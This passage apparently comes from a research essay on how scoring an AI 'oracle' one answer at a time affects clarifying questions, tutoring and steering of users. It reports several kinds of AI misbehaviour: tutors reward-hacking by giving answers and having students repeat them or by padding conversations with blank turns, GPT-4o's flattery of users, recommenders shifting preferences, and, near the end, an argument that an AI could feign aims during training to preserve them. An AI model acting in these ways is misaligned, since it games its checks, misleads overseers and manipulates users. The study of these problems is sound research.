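CollabLLM gained 37 points on ambiguous questions and lost 18 on clear ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the change is a net improvement only when more than about a third of questions are ambiguous. Any test of the loss from per-question scoring therefore needs to include clear questions, because a test with only ambiguous ones would miss the harm of asking when the question is already clear.

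### Rewarding both immediate information and later value

The conflict between the two kinds of question may be avoidable. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) trained a model that asked about most vague requests but rarely asked about clear ones.

The test set contained 250 real requests to a commercial assistant. Each request included everything needed for a good answer, and its goals and details were listed. Two vague versions of each request left out some of this information. In the vaguer one, a request to summarize an article in five bullet points about its economic implications became "Help me work on this article". In the milder one, only the goal was vague and the details remained. A simulated user had the complete request and revealed a missing item only when the model asked about it.

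During training, each candidate question received a reward with two parts:

reward = α · min(n, nₘₐₓ) + average of (F − λL)

The first part rewards immediate information. Here n is the number of missing items that the user's reply supplies, nₘₐₓ caps the credit for any one question, and α sets the weight of this part. The second part scores the rest of the conversation, averaged over simulated continuations. F is an F1 score for how well the information available at the end covers the complete request, and λL penalizes longer conversations.

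Removing each part in turn shows what it contributes. For the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-27B, the table gives the coverage of the model's final answers and the number of missing items it recovered per question when it asked.

| Training reward | Coverage, goal vague | Items per question, goal vague | Coverage, goal and details vague | Items per question, goal and details vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
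| None | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Both parts | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Without look-ahead | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Without immediate reward | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

Without the look-ahead, coverage fell by 0.06 and 0.07. The model recovered almost as many items per question, but the information was less useful for the final answer. The immediate reward alone still produced about three-fifths of the improvement in coverage when only the goal was vague, and about three-quarters when the details were vague too.

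The rest is not the whole loss from setting γ to 0. The immediate reward counts information in the user's next message, which a judge who scores the question before the user replies would not have. Waiting for the reply also gives the model an incentive to influence it, which per-question scoring is supposed to prevent. The incentive is narrower here because only items on a fixed list earn credit, but a designer who uses such a reward still gives up part of the rule's protection.

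Coverage can also improve for reasons other than asking questions. On complete requests, training raised it from 0.58 to 0.74 while the model asked questions only 5.2% of the time, so some of the improvement on vague requests probably reflects better answers in general. Zhang, Bao and colleagues regard their gains as an upper bound because the simulated user always cooperated.

Training a model to ask clarifying questions in one setting may not make it ask them in another. On the same test, the released CollabLLM model asked them for only 3.2% of requests with a vague goal and 4.4% of those whose details were also vague. A model that Zhang, Bao and colleagues trained from the same Llama-3.1-8B base did so for 76.6% and 82.0%. CollabLLM readily asked about ambiguous passages in Abg-CoQA, but this evidently didn't extend to everyday requests with missing information.

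### How often assistants ask

Large commercial models also did little asking in this test. The table shows how often three of them asked a question before answering.

| Model | Only the goal vague | Goal and details vague |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% |

Two human annotators thought at least 96% of a sample of these vague requests called for a question. But they could see the complete request beside the vague one, which made the missing information obvious. All three companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

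The models seem able to ask clarifying questions but unlikely to do so unless prompted. A prompt encouraging questions raised the rate at which Qwen3.5-27B asked them from 1.6% to 38.4% when the goal was vague, and from 2.0% to 47.2% when both the goal and the details were vague. But with that prompt, the model also asked questions in response to 42.8% of complete requests.

Records of real conversations support the same conclusion, though less clearly than the usual summary suggests. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied logs from two chat services. Assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, while users clarified in 6% of theirs. Users were also about 16 times as likely to ask follow-up questions, which seek more information after the speaker has understood what came before. But these comparisons are between assistants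 and users, who have different roles. In a third set of conversations, where a person played the assistant, that person also clarified in only 2% of turns. The difference in follow-up questions is stronger evidence, because users in those conversations asked only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants.

Early misunderstandings tended to continue. In one of the logs, 12% of users' opening messages showed signs of a misunderstanding, such as repeating or correcting an earlier request. After such a message, the next one also showed these signs 30% of the time.

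Shaikh and colleagues then built a test from opening messages that seemed to need a clarification, a follow-up question or neither. Models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 23% accuracy, below the 33% expected by chance. They were right on 96% of messages that needed no question, but asked the appropriate kind of question on only 2% of the others. The test's labels are based on predictions of what users will do next, and some are debatable. For example, "What causes tailbone pain?" is labeled as needing clarification, although many people would be happy with a list of common causes.

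When a model guesses too early, the rest of the conversation can suffer. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one conversation, the user first asked how long it would be before Jay was ready for a snowball fight, and later gave the number of snowballs he needed, how fast he could make them and how fast they melted. Across 15 models, six tasks and more than 200,000 conversations, performance was 39% lower on average than when the model received the full instruction at once. Models kept 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces in one message, so the rewording caused little of the loss.

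The models often made assumptions about missing information, attempted a full solution too soon, and kept relying on it after new information arrived. Their best conversations were only moderately worse than before, but the gap between their best and worst conversations more than doubled. The user would have revealed the rest of the information anyway, so the models could often have done better by waiting.

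*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the failures mainly to a mismatch between what users express and what models infer, and disputes that the models lack ability. It notes that the simulated users never corrected wrong assumptions. Adding a component that rewrote the user's messages to make the intention explicit recovered much of the lost performance.

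Single-turn ratings could explain why models answer too soon, but none of these surveys tests that explanation. Shaikh and colleagues note that models lean towards answering even before developers train them to follow instructions, probably because of the kinds of text they learned from. A low rate of asking questions therefore doesn't measure the loss from setting γ = 0. Measuring that loss requires changing only γ and keeping everything else the same.

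### A procedure for measuring the loss

The published experiments suggest how to adapt the two-copy oracle test to short conversations and add copies that look ahead by different amounts.

1. **Collect requests with a known need.** Record what each questioner wants before the session starts, and prepare a complete and a vague version of the request. Keep a separate set for testing.
2. **Fix the candidate replies.** For each training request, sample several replies from the starting model. Include both direct answers and questions, so that the experiment covers whether to ask as well as what to ask.
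3. **Simulate the continuations once.** Let a user simulator continue the conversation after every candidate, with the starting model giving the later answers. Have one judge score every answer without seeing what comes after it.
4. **Change only the credit.** Rank the candidates by the present score alone for the γ = 0 copy. For the others, add the scores from the next one, two or three turns at γ = 1.
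5. **Train the copies identically.** Use the same starting model, training method and number of steps, and repeat the training with several random seeds.
6. **Test the finished sessions.** Use a different user simulator from the one in training, and mark the final answer against the recorded need. Report the results for vague and complete requests separately, along with how often each copy asked and how many turns it took.

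The loss is the difference in final results between the γ = 0 copy and the best of the other copies. To estimate it for a real service, the researcher should weight the vague and complete requests by how often each occurs there.

Adding up scores can reward needless questions when a request is already clear. Suppose a direct answer scores 1.0 and ends the session, while a needless question scores 0.2 and the answer after it scores 1.0. Asking first then totals 1.2, so the copies with longer credit will learn to ask needless questions. A fixed penalty per turn prevents this if it is greater than 0.2. With a penalty of 0.3, the direct answer totals 0.7 and asking first totals 0.6. The penalty can apply to every copy and keep the comparison fair, because at γ = 0 each candidate takes one turn and their order stays the same.

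The test also has to be large enough. If about 35% of sessions succeed and each of two copies is tested on 250 separate requests, the difference between them has a standard error of about 4 points, which is too large to detect a gain of 4 or 5 points reliably. With 1,960 requests each, the standard error falls to about 1.5 points. Testing both copies on the same requests usually reduces it further, and running each request several times shows whether a copy is consistently better or was lucky in some conversations. This need not be expensive, since Laban and Hayashi estimate that their 200,000 conversations cost about $5,000. They also checked several hundred by hand and found simulation errors in fewer than 5%, a check worth repeating for any new simulator.

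A smaller trial with real people should follow, because simulated users rarely get bored or refuse to answer. Participants would bring their own requests and write down what they need before they start. Graders who don't know which copy wrote the final answer would then compare it with that note. A copy that steered people towards easier questions, as in the mortgage example, would get no credit for doing so.

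## Measuring the loss in tutoring

The benefit of a clarifying question usually appears within a turn or two. The benefit of good teaching may appear only when the student works alone, perhaps weeks later. Suppose a pupil asks an oracle for the sum of the prime factors of 85,085. The oracle could tell her that the factors are 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17, which add up to 53. It could also ask which small prime she would try first. The first reply finishes her homework, but the second may leave her better able to solve the same problem for 34,034 in an exam.

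The education researchers Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven called the choice of how much help to give a student the assistance dilemma. With too little help the student gets stuck, and with too much she learns nothing because the tutor has done the work. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) trained AI tutors to handle this choice better.

### Why a helpfulness score favours telling

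Rating single replies discourages teaching for the same reason it discourages clarifying questions. Suppose a judge gives the full solution 0.9 and the question about primes 0.3. With γ = 0, training favours the solution. Macina and colleagues argue that such ratings are partly why ordinary chat assistants teach badly.

Crediting each reply with the scores of later replies doesn't solve the problem. The oracle is absent when the student takes her exam, so none of its scores reflect how she does on it. A longer horizon can make the problem worse. Suppose she has six homework problems. If the oracle solves them all, its total score is 6 × 0.9 = 5.4. If it guides her through the first in four replies that score 0.3 each, and she then does the other five alone, its total is 1.2. At γ = 1, the oracle does best by keeping her dependent. Tutoring therefore needs both a longer horizon and a score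 that depends on what the student can do afterwards.

A designer could instead reward the conditions that seem to produce learning. *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026) describes a system that controls when students can use generative AI. The system earns a large reward if the student completes the task within five seconds of its last action, which alone would seem to favour early access. The reward also includes terms based on theories of learning, such as one for productive failure, the idea that struggling with a problem first can improve later learning. If those theories are wrong, the terms may reward conditions that don't help students learn.

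### Rewarding success after the conversation

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a 7-billion-parameter tutor, Qwen2.5-7B, by having it talk to a simulated student, Llama-3.1-8B. Each conversation was about one mathematics problem and lasted up to 16 turns. The tutor received an undiscounted session-level reward, meaning one score for the whole session that counts towards the credit for every answer in it. The reward was

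reward = S + λ · (P − 1)

S is the share of correct answers when the student attempts the problem several times after the conversation. P is 1 if every judge accepts the conversation and 0 if any rejects it. The judges were runs of another language model, which checked whether the tutor gave away the solution and whether its guidance was helpful. The weight λ sets the penalty for a rejected conversation.

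Suppose telling the student the answer leads to a solve rate of 0.9 and guiding leads to 0.6. Telling then earns 0.9 − λ, so guiding earns more once λ exceeds 0.3. The table shows the results for six values of λ on 500 test problems. The middle column shows how much the student's solve rate rose from before the conversation.

| Tutor | Rise in solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations that gave the solution away |
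|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

At λ = 0, the reward covered the whole conversation and depended on the student's success, yet the tutor learned to give away the answer nearly every time. The student could copy that answer because it still saw the conversation when it solved the same problem. Rewarding a tutor for the result at the end of a session restores good teaching only if the final score measures learning.

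For the same reason, the experiment can't show how much of the drop from 36.2 to 21.2 points is lost learning. Some of the 36.2 points came from copied answers, which wouldn't help students in an exam. The results also don't change smoothly with λ. The tutor trained at λ = 1.25 beat the one trained at λ = 1 on both measures, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

Penalizing a tutor for giving away answers isn't enough to make it teach well. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues removed S and rewarded only the judges' approval, the tutor gave away the solution in 3.4% of conversations, but the student's solve rate rose by only 7.6 points, a smaller gain than before training. The judges could tell when a tutor was withholding the answer, but apparently not whether its hints worked.

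### Testing the student on a new problem

Macina and colleagues changed the test so that copying wouldn't help. They paired 8,671 problems with variants that need the same method but have different numbers or a different story. The problem about 85,085 is one of theirs, and its variant asks about 34,034. Training on each pair has three stages:

1. **Before the conversation.** The simulated student, again Llama-3.1-8B, attempts the variant 16 times. The share of correct answers is p₀.
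2. **The conversation.** The tutor and student discuss the original problem. The limit is 22 turns, counting the opening instructions, which leaves at most 11 for the tutor.
3. **After the conversation.** A program replaces everything the tutor said with the word "hidden". The student attempts the variant another 16 times, with only its own side of the conversation to refer to. The share of correct answers is p₁.

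If the student improves, the learning gain is

gain = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

which is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved. On the 34,034 problem the student got 3 of its 16 first attempts right. If it got 8 right afterwards, the gain would be (0.5 − 0.1875) / 0.8125, or about 0.38. If the student does no better, the gain is simply p₁ − p₀. A positive gain shrinks if the tutor's replies or hidden reasoning run too long.

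The conversation must also meet two conditions, or the tutor gets −0.2 regardless of how much the student learned. Everything the tutor says must be correct, and the tutor must not give away the solution. A tutor fails the second condition if it states the answer before the student does, names the key method before the student has attempted anything, or lays out the whole solution and leaves only arithmetic. This applies even to hints phrased as questions. For example, "What do you get when you factor out x?" fails if factoring out x is the key step.

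Macina and colleagues trained four versions of a 4-billion-parameter tutor to see what each part contributed. They measured gain and handovers on 494 new problems. They also had each version write the next reply in 500 conversations from MathDial, a collection in which real teachers tutor simulated students. A separate scoring model compared each reply with the teacher's.

| Training | Learning gain | Solution handed over | Reply beat the teacher's |
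|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the two gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Without hiding the tutor's words | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |
| Without the new problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

Removing the gates roughly doubled the rate of handovers but hardly affected the gain. The 95% intervals for the gain overlap (0.21–0.29 and 0.20–0.27), while those for handovers are far apart. With the tutor's words hidden, telling neither raised nor lowered the reward, so training did not discourage a model that already tended to tell. More than a quarter of the turns by the tutor in the third row were blank, and a blank turn gives nothing away, so its 13% is not a success. Each version was trained only once, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

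A simulated student's gain can understate the loss from per-question scoring because it doesn't always reflect large differences in teaching. Two other tutors gave away the solution in 83% and 93% of conversations, yet the student still gained 0.13 and 0.14, compared with 0.19 to 0.29 for all the competent tutors. The student evidently learned a good deal from its own attempts. A tutor trained with γ = 0 might therefore look only slightly worse than one trained on whole conversations, even if it told the student almost everything.

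Rates of telling are comparable only within one study. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B gave solutions away in 29% of conversations before training, while Macina and colleagues found a rate of 93% for the same model. The second study's stricter definition probably explains much of the gap, though the instructions given to the tutor may also have mattered.

The full method worked best in the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters. On MathDial, the share of replies that beat the human teacher's rose from 82% to 89%, compared with 78% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. On Eedi, a second collection, the share fell from 84% to 82%. The model scored 0.79 on MathTutorBench, a broader test of tutoring skills, just behind Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.80.

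A further test, TutorMoments, replays moments from real tutoring with a different simulated student. When told only to tutor, the trained model scored highest for building up the student's understanding (0.96, against 0.83 for Claude Opus 4.8) and second to Claude for rigour (0.44 against 0.48). When the instructions listed the marking criteria, Claude's rigour score rose to 0.92, but the trained model's rose only to 0.67. As with clarifying questions, large commercial models can do much of this when prompted but don't by default.

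Neither tutoring study trained an otherwise identical copy on single replies, so neither measures the loss at γ = 0. They do show that rewarding the whole conversation can produce a tutor that asks questions rather than giving answers, provided that the test prevents copying and the tutor is penalized for giving answers. A per-question judge could also apply that penalty, since a reply usually shows whether the tutor gave the answer away. Such a judge would have more difficulty telling which of several permissible hints will help.

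### What a one-problem horizon trains out

Experienced teachers give less help as a student improves, for example by setting a problem for her to do alone. This is called support fading. Macina and colleagues looked for it by sorting the moves of their 27-billion-parameter tutor in 100 TutorMoments conversations into 13 kinds. Training changed the mix considerably:

| Move | Before training | After training |
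|---|---|---|
| Asking guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking the student to justify a step | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Explaining | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying answers | 15.5% | 2.2% |

The rate of setting independent work fell to 0.0%. The paper attributes this to the training horizon. Each training conversation covered one problem and ended with a test, but the benefits of independent work appear over several problems.

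A made-up example shows why scoring a tutor on one problem at a time discourages independent work. A student has done two fraction problems with help and is starting a third. If the tutor guides her again, her gain on this problem is 0.30. If she works alone, she loses time on a false start and her gain is 0.20, but the practice adds 0.05 to her gain on each later problem. With four more problems to come, working alone loses 0.10 on this problem and adds 0.20 over the later ones. A tutor scored only on the current problem will always guide her, because its score includes the loss but not the later gains. Working alone comes out ahead only if the score covers at least three later problems.

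A session-level reward moves the capability loss to a longer timescale without removing it. The tutor's opening question earned credit for a test up to ten replies later, which is a long horizon compared with per-question scoring. But over a course of 50 problems, the same reward amounts to setting γ to 0 between problems. It therefore discourages support fading, just as scoring single replies discourages guiding questions. A reward for a whole course might in turn discourage anything that helps only in the next one.

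The explanation fits the reward well, but Macina and colleagues didn't test it directly by training a tutor on conversations with several problems. Other features of the method may have contributed. The final test used only what the student had written in the conversation, which favours prompting her to write more over leaving her to work alone. But encouragement, which didn't affect the reward, stayed at about 2% of moves, while independent work disappeared, which suggests that independent work lowered the reward.

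Tutoring systems have long had this problem. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Pedagogical Policy Induction*, Zhou, Azizsoltani and colleagues distinguish decisions about whole problems from decisions about single steps. They observe that most data-driven systems treat the two alike or independently of each other, and disregard their long-term effects. A tutor can decide whether to give a hint based on the current problem, but has to consider the rest of the course when deciding whether to withdraw help.

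### Why a simulated student is harder to exploit

Rewarding learning gain gives a tutor an incentive to lower the student's starting score. Suppose a student would score 0.5 before a lesson and 0.6 after it, for a normalized gain of 0.2. If the tutor could confuse her before the first test so that she scored 0.2, the same final score would give a gain of 0.5.

Macina and colleagues prevent this in two ways. They measure and store p₀ before any conversation takes place, so the tutor can't change it. They also freeze the student's parameters throughout training, so each conversation starts with an identical student that has no memory of earlier ones. The tutor therefore can't gradually train the student to ask easier questions or expect less.

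The tutor can still exploit the student within a conversation. During development, some tutors stated the answer and then asked the student to repeat it, because the student's words stayed visible during the test. This is a small example of multi-step reward hacking, which means reaching a high score through an undesired plan that needs at least two steps. Stating the answer gained nothing until the student repeated it, so scoring each reply separately would have given the first step no credit for the second. Other tutors filled the conversation with empty turns and collected the reward for what the student worked out unaided. The researchers found these tricks by reading conversations and by having a separate judge estimate how much of the work the student had done. The final version of the correctness gate also rejects tutors that ask students to repeat supplied content or never engage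 with the problem.

A real student remembers earlier lessons, so her starting point in each lesson after the first depends partly on the tutor. Suppose two tutors each give two lessons to a student who starts with a solve rate of 0.4.

| Teaching | Lesson 1 | Start of lesson 2 | End of lesson 2 | Gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.67 + 0.50 | 1.17 |
| Quickly forgotten | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.50 + 0.83 | 1.33 |

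The lasting teaching scores higher on the first lesson, 0.67 to 0.50, when each lesson is scored separately. If the first lesson also gets credit for the gain in the second, the forgettable teaching scores higher because it leaves more to relearn. So the short horizon that removed support fading also removes an incentive to leave students with gaps. A designer could keep the longer horizon and measure the whole course against one test taken before the first lesson. Both students would then show the same gain, from 0.4 to 0.9, so the forgettable teaching would get no extra credit.

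Even with a fixed starting test, real students' scores can overstate how much a tutor has taught them. A tutor that earns credit across lessons might steer a student towards topics that are easy to test, or flatter her to get a high rating if ratings form part of the score. She might also guess carelessly on the first test because she knows it doesn't count, which would inflate her apparent progress. Simulated students rule out much of this by design, so a tutor's good behaviour with them is weak evidence of how it would behave with real students over a year.

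### Trials with human students

Min Chi's group at North Carolina State University has compared, in real classes, ways of rewarding a tutor called Deep Thought, which teaches undergraduates to write logical proofs. Before each problem, the tutor chooses between showing a worked example, which sets out an expert's solution step by step, and asking the student to solve the problem with hints. This choice is a simple form of the assistance dilemma.

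In *Exploring Induced Pedagogical Strategies Through a Markov Decision Process Framework*, Shen (2018) derived two policies from the records of 306 earlier students, whose tutor had made its choices at random. The course has six levels, each ending with a test problem. The immediate reward was the change in score from one level to the next. The delayed reward, given only at the end, was the change in score from level 1 to level 6. If a student scored 50, 60, 55, 70, 80 and 90, the immediate rewards would be 10, −5, 15, 10 and 10, which add up to the delayed reward of 40.

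Because the totals are equal, the two rewards differ only in timing. Both policies maximized a discounted return, so even the one trained on immediate rewards could account for a decision's effect on later levels. The experiment therefore tests whether scores along the way help a system learn which decisions mattered, and doesn't test per-question scoring. Shen suggests they do help, because discounting makes a reward at the end too small to guide early decisions.

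The trial randomly assigned 106 students to the immediate policy, the delayed policy or random choices, and 94 finished. The three groups' scores on a later class exam did not differ significantly. Shen then split the students by how quickly they had worked through level 1. Among the slower half, those with the immediate policy beat those with random choices, while the delayed policy showed no significant advantage over random.

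This is modest evidence for immediate rewards. The comparison rests on 18 students with the immediate policy and 12 with random choices, and it doesn't show that the immediate policy beats the delayed one. In an earlier trial of the same tutor, the faster students were the ones who responded, so the subgroup looks partly chosen in hindsight. The immediate policy also relied more on worked examples, with 65 rules for showing one and 21 for setting a problem, compared with 18 and 48 for the delayed policy. If anything, the policy that showed more solutions did better, which suggests that withholding answers isn't always better for beginners.

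Sanz Ausin, Azizsoltani and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pedagogical Policy Induction*, used a statistical model to estimate how much each decision had contributed to the final result. They trained one policy using those estimates as rewards and another using only the final result. Neither policy led to significantly different results from random choices on any measure of learning. Students who started with more knowledge did benefit from the policy trained on estimated rewards, but the researchers tested the two policies in different semesters and never compared them directly.

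It is also unclear which students benefit. *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task* (Ruan, Nie and colleagues, 2023) describes a tutor that used reinforcement learning to adapt the support children received while learning about volume. In both of the paper's studies, the children with the lowest initial scores gained most, the opposite of the pattern Sanz Ausin and colleagues found. The tutors, subjects taught and students' ages all differed, so the results don't necessarily conflict, but a designer can't assume that a scoring rule will affect all students alike.

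The Deep Thought trial found no overall difference, but it was too small to show that the choice of reward makes no difference. With about 33 students per group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, which would be very large for a change in teaching method, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, a trial would need nearly 400 students per group, and more if whole classes rather than individuals were assigned to each tutor.

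A trial of that size could extend the two-copy oracle test to tutoring. Researchers would train three copies of one language-model tutor. They would credit each reply with its own score when training the first copy, the score for the whole problem when training the second, and the score for a unit of several weeks when training the third. Each student would use one copy throughout the unit, then take an exam without it and another a month or two later to measure retention. The researchers should also record how often students asked for help over the unit. Students might give excellent ratings to a tutor that had learned to keep them dependent on it, and the harm would show up only in the exams.

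## Measuring how much steering the rule prevents

A designer who accepts fewer clarifying questions and weaker tutoring in exchange for per-question scoring should know how much steering the rule prevents. This is the steering an oracle would have learned if it had been trained over a longer horizon. The amount could be large or almost zero, depending on the questioners, the judge and the training method. The rule doesn't prevent flattery or deception that raises the score of a single answer, and a failure at OpenAI in the spring of 2025 shows how serious that can be.

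### Flattery that pays at once

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Three days later OpenAI began to restore an earlier version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. In what it called an early assessment, the company said it believed that this signal and other changes, including changes to how the model used memory and recent data, had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. In a shorter statement earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

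A thumbs-up applies to one reply, so per-question scoring would not have prevented this, though a judge who marks down flattery might have. Neither statement reports that the model led people towards questions it could answer more easily, so the episode is weak evidence about steering from one question to the next.

The choice of which version to release did depend on users' later behavior. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many versions of the update, and a handful were tested with real users. According to four employees, one version stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone said this version felt off, but OpenAI released it anyway. So even if every reward in training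 had been based on a single reply, the company would still have been selecting for an effect on people's habits.

After the rollback, OpenAI planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That may catch flattery that users come to regret. But it also lengthens the horizon over which the model is rewarded, which again rewards the model for changing what satisfies users.

### Testing whether a learner ignores the future

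In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) describe what they call the first published method for testing whether a training method hides such an incentive from a learner. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. An incentive is hidden if the learner behaves as though it did not exist, and setting γ to 0 is supposed to hide the incentive to influence later inputs.

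A learner that doesn't exploit an incentive may just be too weak to find it. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two tiny environments in which any learner that could detect the incentive would be expected to follow it. They called these unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on software.

In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers each round. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, doing this raises the expected squared error on the second number from 1 to about 1.25, and lowers the error on the first number in the next round from 1 to 0. A learner passes if it doesn't make that trade.

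The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. The table gives its reward.

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Whatever the learner did before, defecting earns 0.5 more now and reduces the next round's reward by 1. Cooperating therefore earns more overall, after discounting, when γ is above 0.5, and at γ = 0 the learner should always defect. Defection is the desired result here because a cooperating learner gives up present reward to improve its own future situation. An oracle does the same thing when it answers a mortgage question in little detail to get an easier second question.

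Ordinary training passed both tests almost every time.

### How an outer loop revived the incentive

Developers often run a second process around training. One example is population-based training, in which many learners train in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly alters settings such as the learning rate. Krueger and colleagues added this outer loop to both tests without changing the inner training, so γ stayed at 0 in the prisoner's dilemma. Large populations often failed, and shorter intervals made failure more likely because they allowed more rounds of copying.

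This happens partly because the outer loop works on a longer timescale. A steady cooperator earns 0 per round and a steady defector earns −0.5, so over several rounds the cooperators come out ahead and the outer loop copies them, even though the training inside each learner pushes it to defect. A different outer loop, which maximised total reward over a set number of rounds, produced cooperation only when that number was greater than one.

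Population-based training produced cooperation even when it compared learners on a single round. The likely reason is that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, and so tends to have a higher reward now. Selecting on one round's reward therefore favors cooperators, even though it ignores later rewards.

The same correlation can mislead a learner with no outer loop. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of what each action earns. In 10 of 30 runs with γ = 0 and occasional random moves, it settled on cooperating most of the time. Because the learner usually repeated its last move, most of its experience of cooperating came after cooperating, and most of its experience of defecting came after defecting. Its averages therefore didn't show that defecting would have added 0.5 whichever move came before. Krueger and colleagues had to arrange the starting conditions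 to get this result, including a planted memory of a bad result from defecting. Without those conditions, the learner always ended up defecting.

An oracle's developer could make a similar mistake. Suppose thin answers occur mostly in conversations that earlier thin answers have made easy. If the training program averages scores by type of answer, thin answers will seem to cause high scores that are due to easy questions. Comparing several answers to the same question, as Wu and colleagues did when training their model to ask clarifying questions, avoids this error because all the answers follow the same conversation.

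To counter the outer loop's effect, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. A learner that sacrifices reward to improve its situation then leaves the benefit to the next learner. Because the sacrifice no longer improves the first learner's rank, the outer loop stops copying that learner. Context swapping reduced failures in both tests to near the level of ordinary training, but with only ten learners and a comparison after every round, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

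### A simulated news service

The unit tests are deliberately artificial, so Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrived, the recommender chose the top article, and the user clicked on an article. Seeing an article on a topic always made that type of user more interested in that topic. Users who liked the top article also became more likely to return. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. Its accuracy could improve either because it got better at predicting or because its audience became more predictable.

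The researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training, which copied between learners every ten steps, and 20 without it. Each trial used 20 learners. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users changed faster, and users' interests shifted faster and further. In these simulations, a single type of user typically came to dominate the service within a few hundred steps.

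A more accurate recommender might shift its audience more simply because it is better at its job, so it is fairer to compare learners of equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, the learners with the outer loop changed the audience more than the others did, while at low accuracy they changed it less. Only fairly capable learners seem to have found the incentive, so finding no steering in a weak model is not very reassuring.

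The pattern held only when the initial mix of users was roughly even and the audience changed faster than individual interests did. Users also shifted without any outer loop, because the simulation was built so that every recommendation influenced them.

Context swapping worked poorly here. It made no clear difference to the amount of change when used with population-based training, and mainly slowed learning when used without it. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuited to this setting because the audiences become more different over time, so a recommender that has learned one audience is badly prepared for the next. An oracle service could try something similar by sending each question in a session to a different copy. Each new copy would also receive the transcript, so it would know more about its questioner than the recommender knew about its new audience. That difference makes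 the method worth testing in an oracle service, but doesn't show that it would work.

Later work shows more clearly that a short horizon doesn't stop a system from changing people. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) compared simulated users under three recommenders, which maximised long-term reward, maximised immediate reward or chose at random. Under the random recommender, users' preferences stayed fairly diffuse and drifted in one direction, while the other two recommenders pushed them in the opposite direction. The short-term recommender had no incentive to plan this shift, but showing people what they will click on can still change their later preferences.

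Researchers have since tested language models too, in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments on multi-step reward hacking and in work on manipulation learned from simulated user feedback. Those settings are simulated, so the results can't show how much a per-question oracle would change what real people ask.

### Short-term rewards and long-term aims

A more basic doubt about the rule is whether training produces a system that wants reward, as the case for the rule assumes. Training keeps whatever internal workings scored well, and systems with quite different aims may score equally well on single questions. We can't conclude that the oracle won't steer unless we know which of those systems training tends to produce.

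*Non-myopia stories*, a forum post that gathers arguments from several writers, lists six ways in which a system with short-term rewards could end up with long-term aims. Its example is an AI that receives a reward each evening for the stamps it collected that day. If the AI is a language model, it might imitate a person who makes long-term plans. It might also learn the aim "collect stamps" because that is simpler than "collect stamps until midnight". An outer loop could select for stamps collected over many days, as in the work of Krueger and colleagues. The AI could agree to do something tomorrow in return for stamps now. Or its judge might score each day's work by its expected later effects, so that the AI learns to estimate and pursue those effects.

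The sixth way involves deception, and the post takes the argument from Evan Hubinger. Suppose the AI cares only about today's blue stamps. It passes up stamps of other colours and scores badly, so training changes it. Training could raise its score by making it care about blue stamps forever, because it would then have a reason to collect every colour during training, so as to keep its aim intact and pursue it later.

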